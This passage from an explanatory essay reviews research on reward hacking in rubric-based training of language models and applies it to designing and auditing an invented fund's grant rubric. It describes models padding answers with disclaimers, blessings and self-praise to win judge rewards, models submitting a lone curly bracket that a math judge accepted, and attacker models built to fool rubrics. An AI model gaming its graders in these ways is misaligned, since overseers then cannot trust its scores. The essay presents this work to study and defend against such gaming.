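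But an outside test suggests that the model did get worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores they report imply about a fifth.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training with the weak judge still produced a better model than the original on this test, but the score fell between steps 200 and 450, more than half of the training, while the official reward kept rising.

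The researchers used other language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. The examples below are invented.

| Type of failure | Share of cases | What the check requires | Text that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound check met | 36.0% | The number of wells and the name of the person sampling them | "We will test 40 wells in May." |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | What happens to a well that fails the test | "The safety of every household comes first." |
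| Topic matched instead of the claim | 29.4% | A statement that boiling does not remove arsenic | "Boiling is an important consideration where arsenic is present." |

In the second row, the judge infers that people who care about safety would close a bad well. In the third, the text mentions boiling and arsenic but makes no claim about whether boiling works. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total. Better judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but still make the same types.

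### When the judge is right and the rubric is not

Mahmoud and colleagues could use the strong judge to look for the second cause. They compared the answers of the medical model trained with that judge to the original model's answers on 500 questions. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%.

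The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on being correct or leaving out bad material. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100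 characters to about 5,800.

Such rubrics can contain strange requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from the same collection, for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Some of its 16 checks require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", at least two uses of each of two technical names for the injury, and a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors, while others require a brief answer that keeps to the age range. A parent who only wanted to know the age would be better served by a single sentence, which would fail most of the checks.

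Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these patterns don't prove that presence-based criteria caused the decline. Their correlations also suggest that the trained model's individual claims did not become less reliable. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. Much of the drop in correctness may therefore come from answers making more claims.

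### Does this favour overall judgment?

This is some of the best evidence for overall judgment. A rubric's author can list facts that a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way an answer might ramble or mislead. A judge who considers the whole answer can penalise faults that nobody listed. After training, the rubrics mainly measured what the model had learned to include, but judges working without rubrics still noticed what had got worse.

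However, the judges without rubrics were still using a general one, because they had to score completeness, correctness, concision, relevance and safety separately before giving an overall score. They also had to count false claims and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Under those rules, a longer answer loses marks even if its error rate stays the same.

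The comparison also gave the general scale an advantage, because the model had never trained on it. If judges using that scale had supplied the rewards, the model might have learned to exploit them instead. Judges that give a single verdict can also be exploited. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges that simply decide whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one. One of them accepted a lone curly bracket as correct for 63% of problems. Models trained with judges of this kind sometimes learned to submit such strings instead of solving the problems, although the researchers had first taught the models to produce them occasionally.

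The decline was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the trained medical model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points. In science, where the decline was smallest, the trained model still lost most comparisons with the original, winning 37.6%. All these judges were language models, and each training set-up ran only once.

In at least one experiment, on text much closer to a grant proposal, human experts preferred the results of rubric training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. For each research goal, another model had extracted ten requirements from a published paper. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans, and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of goals.

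Two features of that training may explain the better result. The researchers imposed a strict length limit because plans had become much longer in early experiments. And a plan passed a check only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, which ruled out vague proposals and overlooked flaws, among other things, so mentioning a topic was not enough. However, the experts only read the plans and nobody carried them out, so a plan that merely read well could still have impressed them.

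### Planting a bias to watch the hacking start

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to say when hacking begins or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias. In their environment, called CHERRL, the reward is

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

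The bonus was 1 if the answer had a particular irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers could track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

A small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Blessings became dominant from about step 68 in health conversations, while self-praise did not become dominant until step 478 in an instruction-following task. The model generally found a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the answers. The most natural-looking padding may therefore spread first.

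Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find where the hacking began from training logs, without knowing the planted bias. Their best agent found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps from the reference point. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. A single answer containing a blessing may look harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when a reader compares early answers with late ones.

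### Scoring on a changing part of the rubric

Shan and Shao describe rubric hacking as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria. Yang and colleagues propose a method called Rubric Dropout, which varies the criteria during training. At each step, it ignores a random part of each rubric and calculates the reward from the remaining checks. It scores all answers to a question at that step on the same checks, so they remain comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

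Yang and colleagues first trained models without it. The training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model climbed to 72% on the hardest HealthBench questions, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. In the science runs, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the maximum length. Like BABEL's essays, they had the structure of a good answer without much content.

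Dropping about half the checks raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no checks were dropped. Dropping between 30% and 50% of the checks worked best. In medicine, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few checks remained to cover what mattered.

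Random dropping works less well when several checks test for the same thing. If two checks duplicate each other and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the model usually still earns the reward. A version called Block Dropout removes similar checks as a group, which added another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single training runs, so gains this small may be due to chance. The team ran one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the checks dropped. The first run averaged 26.2%, which is 3.0 points above ordinary training and the largest gain reported in medicine. The second averaged 23.1%, just below the 23.2% for ordinary training. The science results are more convincing because dropout improved the score at all three model sizes and both rates tested.

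*RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates the hacking before training begins and repairs the rubric so that it detects the defects the simulation exposes.

### How far this resembles a person with a chatbot

Applicants who revise with a chatbot don't retrain the model, and they seldom learn the scores of more than a few versions. But unlike the models trained in these experiments, they can usually read the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the rubric for each question, the panel scored its answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. Without the rubric, the models never scored that high at any point in their training. These rubrics stated many of the facts that an answer needed. A grant form doesn't, so reading it helps applicants less, unless they are willing to invent the facts.

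Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested what a model can do when it is given a rubric but no training. They created tasks that demand a firm conclusion from documents that can't support one. In one task, the documents contained no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the question demanded an exact probability that it does. On one check, a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An honest answer explaining that the evidence didn't allow an estimate scored 36 out of 100. A model that had read the rubric answered 0.0% and scored 100.

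Across 150 tasks, rubrics written by eleven models scored an unsupported answer at least as highly as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases. On 45 of the hardest tasks, rubrics based on a record of what the evidence did and didn't support never did so. But the rates depend heavily on how the researchers decided that an answer was unsupported. For one set of rubrics and answers, changing only that check raised the rate from 33% to 76%.

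Repeated revision can inflate scores too. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times, using scores and comments from a second copy of the model. The second copy's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

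An applicant who asks the same chat to mark each draft may therefore overrate the essay. The institution is less likely to do so. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 was given the essays without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. But the earlier rewriting experiments showed that revision can still raise a separate reviewer's score somewhat.

The closest parallel to training may be a whole population of applicants who copy what worked for others. Lyu and colleagues found a simple rule for which loophole a model exploits first:

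exposure = how often the model tries it × how often the judge accepts it

In all 12 main runs in which any exploitation occurred, the loophole with the highest exposure before training was the first to be exploited. Acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the first loophole in six of those runs, and frequency alone in two.

If applicants learn in a similar way, the rule could help a fund find its weakest point. Suppose 200 applicants flatter the panel and 5% succeed because of it, 60 reuse another project's budget and 50% get away with it, and 20 invent a laboratory quotation and 90% get away with it. Flattery then succeeds 10 times, the reused budget 30 times and the invented quotation 18 times. The reused budget gives other applicants the most successful examples to copy, even though flattery is more common and the invented quotation works more reliably.

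## Designing rubrics that resist persuasion

Suppose the invented water fund has found out which loopholes its applicants copy, and decides to rewrite its rubric. It gives small research grants on the strength of one paragraph, which a reviewer scores from 1 to 5 for being clear, novel and feasible. Two proposals have arrived. The first reads:

"This timely and innovative study will pioneer a community-centred approach to safe water behaviour. Building on strong partnerships and extensive preliminary work, our experienced team will apply a rigorous mixed-methods design to deliver actionable insights. The project is fully costed, carefully scheduled and ready to begin."

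The second reads:

"We want to know if people stop using a bad pump when we paint it red. A student at the farm college tried paper signs in 2019 and hardly anyone took notice (Okoro's thesis, college library). The clinic's list, attached, has 24 pumps over the arsenic limit. We'll paint 12, picked by lot, and put signs on the other 12. Joan Mercer will count who draws water at each pump, one morning before and one a month after. That's 48 mornings at £20, so £960, plus £90 for paint. If the red pumps lose no more people than the ones with signs, paint doesn't work."

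A reviewer in a hurry might give the first proposal 4, 5 and 4, and the second 4, 2 and 3. The first then wins 13 to 9 because its description of itself uses almost the same words as the rubric.

### Six checks instead of three adjectives

The fund replaces the three scores with six questions. For each of the first five, the grader must copy out the words that answer the question, and for the sixth, any claim without a source.

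| Old criterion | New check | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1. Which result would show that the idea is wrong? | None given | Red pumps lose no more people than pumps with signs |
| Clear | 2. What will the applicant count or measure? | None given | People drawing water at each pump |
| Novel | 3. Which earlier study comes closest? | None given | Okoro's thesis |
| Feasible | 4. Who will collect the data? | "Our experienced team" | Joan Mercer |
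| Feasible | 5. What will each part cost? | "Fully costed", but no figures | £960 and £90 |
| All three | 6. Does every claim about the past or present have a source? | No: "extensive preliminary work" | Yes: the thesis and the clinic's list |

The first proposal now passes none of the checks and the second passes all six.

Checks 1 to 5 require claims that somebody could test. The best support for this requirement comes from the security reports, where Asgari and colleagues found that the content of the checks mattered far more than the model applying them. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for exam answers. With a rubric, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, but without one, scores rose and differed more between judges. Both findings are strong, but the graders could compare submissions with an inventory or an official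 answer. A fund has neither, so the evidence for proposals is indirect.

The fund limits Check 4 to one fact, rather than asking both who will collect the data and when, because LLM judges often accept a partial answer. This was the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found. In a typical case from *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), one item asked whether a paper gave the size of each group for every statistical model it had tested. The LLMs often found the sizes for one model and didn't check the rest, so the revised checklist asks separately about the final model and about all of them. This mistake is well established, but it is less clear how much splitting the question helps.

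Separate answers may matter most when the grader has to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how well judges found omissions in AI-written clinical notes. A judge that had a list of the expected facts but gave each note a single score reached 0.634 on the study's measure of detection. Marking each fact on such a list as present or absent raised this to 0.786. The single scores took only four different values across 198 notes. In the security experiment, answering point by point added almost nothing, perhaps because six points are easy to keep track of.

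A text fails the sixth check because of something it contains. If a rubric has only questions like the first five, an extra statement can raise the score but never lower it. That may be why the medical answers got longer and worse after training on mostly presence-based rubrics.

The new rubric still lets through a third proposal, which a chatbot wrote after reading the six questions. It says that Peter Hale will count users at 30 pumps for £1,500, names a real thesis as the closest study, and attaches a survey showing which pumps are contaminated. Hale doesn't exist and nobody carried out the survey, but the proposal passes every check because a grader who sees only the paragraph and its attachment can't tell it from the second proposal.

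### What quoting the evidence adds

The fullest test of making a grader quote is Rulers, a scoring method that appeared in January 2026. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe three stages:

1. Lock the rubric. A language model turns the written rubric into a few traits, 20 checklist items and rules about evidence. The program stores this version with a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text, and uses it for every submission.
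2. Score with quotations. The program numbers the sentences of the submission. An LLM judge scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies quotations, and the program confirms that each one appears word for word where the judge said it would.
3. Calibrate. From 200 texts that people have already scored, a statistical model learns how the checklist results correspond to human marks.

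The items for each trait combine into a share:

trait share = sum of item scores / (2 × number of items)

If a submission scores 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on five items, it earns 6 of 10 possible points, which converts to a trait score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Some criteria, such as organisation, can't be assessed by quoting a single sentence. For those, the judge can cite a paragraph or give a short diagnosis with supporting passages. If no passage would settle an item, the judge can flag it for human review.

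Hong and colleagues tested Rulers on four collections of human-scored texts. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a score two marks out counts four times as much as one that is one mark out. The table gives the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. "Calibrated" means that the method's final scores also went through Rulers' third stage.

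| Texts | Number tested | One overall score | One overall score, calibrated | Ordinary checklist, calibrated | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 7,421 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 1,979 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 1,038 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Descriptions of data (WebNLG) | 611 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

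After calibration, the ordinary checklist did barely better than a single overall score. Rulers did much better than both on essays, but its lead over the checklist on the other two collections was within the margin of error. With two Llama models as judges, the ordinary checklist scored higher than Rulers on summaries even without calibration.

Some of the gain on essays may have little to do with quotations. Calibration could use several trait scores and other signals from Rulers, but only the final score from the other methods. In the published example, a school essay about a relief programme, those signals included the essay's length. E-rater also used length, and the BABEL generator exploited it. Hong and colleagues don't show how much weight length received.

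They also removed one stage at a time. Dropping the quotations lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, and dropping the locked rubric lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07. These losses are consistent in direction but small relative to their margins of error, so the evidence that quoting makes scores more accurate is weak. The better reason to require quotations is that they let a second person see in seconds why a grader answered "yes".

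Hong and colleagues tested robustness by reversing the order of the rubric and rewording it, and agreement stayed fairly stable. That is useful for an institution whose staff may phrase the same rule differently, but the tests didn't measure resistance to persuasion, because the submissions stayed the same. The quotation check also can't expose Peter Hale, since the sentence about him is in the proposal. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that it may be easier to tailor submissions to a transparent, standardised scorer.

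### Attacking a rubric before applicants do

*PReMISE*, a method from Amazon, measures resistance more directly. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, used three language models for each criterion. An attacker read the criterion and wrote a response meant to score highly while defeating its purpose. A judge scored the response from 0 to 10. A verifier, which saw neither the score nor the attacker's strategy, decided whether the response was genuine. Their measure is

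Verified Fool Rate = attacks that scored at least 7 and that the verifier called exploits / all attacks

The rate was 46.4% for rubrics drawn from four collections of human preferences. Roy and colleagues then let a model repair the criteria using a fixed set of seven edit types, four of which are abridged below.

| Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the score | Score factual accuracy from 1 to 5 | The same, but at most 2 if any claim is verifiably false |
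| Refuse credit for surface features | The response is well organised | The same, with no credit for headings or lists that add no content |
| Name something observable | The response shows good reasoning | It states its assumptions and its steps, and the conclusion follows |
| Stop good parts offsetting a fatal one | Average the separate scores | The same, but at most 2 overall if correctness scores below 3 |

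The repairs cut the fool rate to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement between judges. A more aggressive set cut it to 29.9%, but agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that wording can make a rubric harder to fool, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded against the rubric with the first repairs.

The verifier was also imperfect. It labeled 22 of 42 sampled responses as exploits, and a majority of three human readers agreed about 16 of those. The judge predicted which of two responses people preferred with 65.0% accuracy before the repairs and 64.9% after. One of the judges did about as well with no rubric as with the best rubric.

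Specific rubrics were easier to fool than broad ones, with a fool rate of 46.4% compared with 33.0% for a rubric of four broad qualities, including helpfulness and clarity. Roy and colleagues explain that attackers know exactly what to imitate when a criterion is specific. Given "base claims on evidence", for instance, they can add citations that support nothing. So many kinds of response satisfy a broad criterion that attackers can seldom find a clear way to violate it. The water fund should therefore expect more convincing forgeries in response to its six questions than it received under the criterion "feasible".

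Telling graders to look out for persuasive language is unlikely to help much, because a plausible error in calm language can mislead them as much as flattery can. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of explaining an answer to judges that read both text and images. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, and their ratings had almost no relation to how far the judges were misled.

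### Choosing the scoring rule

Suppose each of the six checks wrongly fails 4% of sound proposals, independently of the others. If a proposal must pass all six, 78% of sound proposals pass. If the fund requires the sixth check but allows one failure among the other five, 95% pass. The empty first proposal still fails, although a proposal that leaves out only its costs would now pass. The fund could ask that applicant for the missing figures.

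Failing a check should be enough to reject a proposal only if that failure would be a serious fault in any project. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman (2026) similarly separates integrity violations in scientific papers, such as fake citations or missing data, from signs of quality, such as preregistration or statistical significance, whose value depends on the field and the question. She argues that if reviewers reward those signs everywhere, authors will produce more of them and neglect work that earns no credit, such as better theory. She bases this more on experience since psychology's replication crisis than on a direct test.

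A total score hides which faults a submission has. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three literature students scored 24 machine-written and six student essays with a 100-point rubric. The machine-written essays got higher totals because they did better on the formal criteria that the rubric rewarded, which does not mean they were better in every respect. The sample is tiny, but any institution can avoid the problem by checking the answers for each criterion before the total.

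The fund also needs someone to read the whole proposal. Joan Mercer's project could pass all six checks and still be pointless if the valley is due to get piped water before her second count. An open question, such as "Is there any other reason why this project would fail?", lets a reader who knows the valley mention this. A similar question worked well in the security experiment, although the judge there had the full inventory. Polish has the most influence on an overall reading, so the fund could use that reading to refer a proposal to a second reader, but not to rescue one that has failed the sixth check.

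### Testing the rubric

Before using the rubric, the fund should test it on proposals whose quality it already knows and report separately what share of the empty ones it catches and what share of the sound ones it passes. For sound examples, the fund can use proposals from past projects that worked. To make equally fluent empty ones, it could remove the facts from some of those proposals and ask a chatbot to smooth over the gaps. Some of the empty proposals should also contain invented specifics, or the test will make the rubric look safer than it is. A small test can miss errors, since a rubric that rejects none of 50 sound proposals could still have a true false-rejection rate as high as 6%.

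Agreement between graders cannot replace known answers. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five LLM judges scored texts from three collections, and an editor model rewrote the parts of the rubrics on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another (by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance and used nearly 130,000 judgments, so this is fairly strong evidence that a clearer rubric can make judges agree on the wrong answer.

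The test should also record why the grader rejected each flawed text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether models could find answers that relied on a clause which a newer version of a document had replaced. When any objection counted as a catch, one model caught 62% and another 76%. When an objection counted only if the model said the clause was no longer in force, the figures fell to 33% and 24%, reversing the models' ranking. But judging the reasons is difficult. A person and the scoring program agreed on only 35 of 50 replies.

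Rubric designers can add two easy tests of the judge's attention. They can reverse a check and see whether the answer changes. It usually did not for the small, older judge that Bagaria and colleagues studied. They can also score a boastful and a modest version of the same proposal. Borderline proposals are best for this test because Li and colleagues found the clearest differences among papers with middling scores.

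### How many submissions to verify

To expose Peter Hale, the fund has to ask about him. It can't investigate everybody, but it can verify a random sample and penalise the inventions it finds. If the fund verifies a share q of submissions, and verifying an invented one exposes it with probability d, the applicant's risk of exposure is q × d. With V again for the gain from acceptance and L for the loss from exposure, inventing specifics stops paying when

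q > V / [d × (V + L)]

Suppose a grant is worth £2,000 (V), and an applicant caught inventing a claim loses £8,000 in future grants (L) because several funds share a list of banned applicants. To make invention unprofitable, the chance of exposure must exceed V / (V + L), which is 20%. If verification exposes four in five invented claims, the fund must verify more than 25% of claims.

| Loss from exposure | Share to verify if d = 100% | If d = 80% | If d = 50% |
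|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond rejection | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 63% | Cannot deter |
| Four times the gain | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Nine times the gain | 10% | 13% | 20% |

The fund can choose its winners first and verify a quarter of those before it pays them, rather than a quarter of everything it receives. This works because a fabricated claim earns nothing unless the proposal wins. With 40 grants, that means 10 or 11 verifications.

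The fund should usually spread its checks across many winners. Suppose there are 100 winners, the fund has time for 40 telephone calls, and each call has a one-in-three chance of exposing a made-up claim. Four calls about each of ten winners give a dishonest winner an 8% risk of exposure, whereas one call about each of 40 winners gives a 13% risk. If an applicant would lose nine times as much by being caught as they would gain by getting away with it, the risk has to exceed 10% to deter them, so only the second plan works. If a call fails to confirm a claim, the fund should investigate further before it accuses or bans anyone, because a clinic may have lost its list.

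This calculation holds only for applicants who know the risk of being caught and care about it. That risk would not deter a lawyer who files a chatbot's citations without reading them. Someone who can reapply under a new name belongs in the first row of the table, where no sample is large enough. If applicants ignore the threat, verifying 25% of winners with an 80% chance of detection catches only a fifth of the winners who fabricated claims, and the rest keep their grants. For large awards, the fund would do better to verify every winner, perhaps in a short interview.

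### Publishing the criteria or hiding them

Applicants can't tailor their answers to questions they have never seen. According to *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early paper on decision rules that people try to game, organisations often cite gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret, especially in credit scoring. The worry is reasonable, since models in the rubric experiments scored higher when they could read the criteria.

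But applicants learn hidden rules from one another. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a German campaign that collected people's credit reports to work out a secret scoring formula. They define the cost of secrecy as

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

Both error rates are for a rule designed to withstand some gaming. Such a rule can reject many capable applicants if they misunderstand it even slightly. Suppose the water fund secretly requires at least 12 pumps, but applicants infer from past winners that ten are enough. Those who could easily have included 12 include ten, and the fund rejects them all for being two pumps short.

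In an experiment with data on loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the decision rule could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. They also found cases in which hiding the rule reduced errors. Later theoretical work mostly supports openness. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes a decision-maker makes in the worst case. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that even a decision-maker who picks rules at random can gain by revealing each choice, because some applicants will answer truthfully if that is enough to pass.

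These models assume that changing an answer takes the applicant money or effort. That is true of a loan applicant who has to pay off a credit card, but hardly true of a chatbot adding two pumps to a list. The results are therefore a better guide to requirements that involve outside evidence than to questions about the text alone.

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) gives a reason to treat questions and audits differently. If a town has few police and low fines, telling drivers where the police are will at least stop speeding on those roads. If there are many police, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, keeping the police locations secret makes drivers slow down everywhere.

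Suppose each winning proposal contains five important facts and the water fund can verify one. If it picks the fact at random, an applicant who has invented one of the five has a 20% chance of being caught. That is enough to deter applicants who would lose nine times what they stand to gain, so the fund should keep its choice secret when the stakes are that lopsided. If applicants would lose only as much as they stand to gain, a 20% chance won't deter them. The fund might then announce that it will always verify the most important fact, such as the list of contaminated pumps, and accept that applicants will be less deterred from inventing the other four.

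Institutions already mix the two approaches. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that university instructors often give students a general rubric and mark with more specific criteria that they keep private. This makes it harder for students to tailor their work to the rubric, but they can lose marks for leaving out something nobody asked for. The fund would do better to publish its six questions and how it combines the answers, and hide only which facts it will verify. Publishing the questions helps applicants with sound proposals supply facts they already have, as the study of sick-leave letters found. A chatbot can answer the questions too, but the audit is meant to catch false answers.

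Open criteria are also easier to challenge. Hullman argues that any automated review policy can be gamed, so its designers should state why they think each signal indicates quality and let the people affected argue with them. If a grader overlooks the sentence about Joan Mercer, an applicant who knows the criteria can point to it and ask for another decision, while an applicant who fails a secret check may never learn of the mistake.
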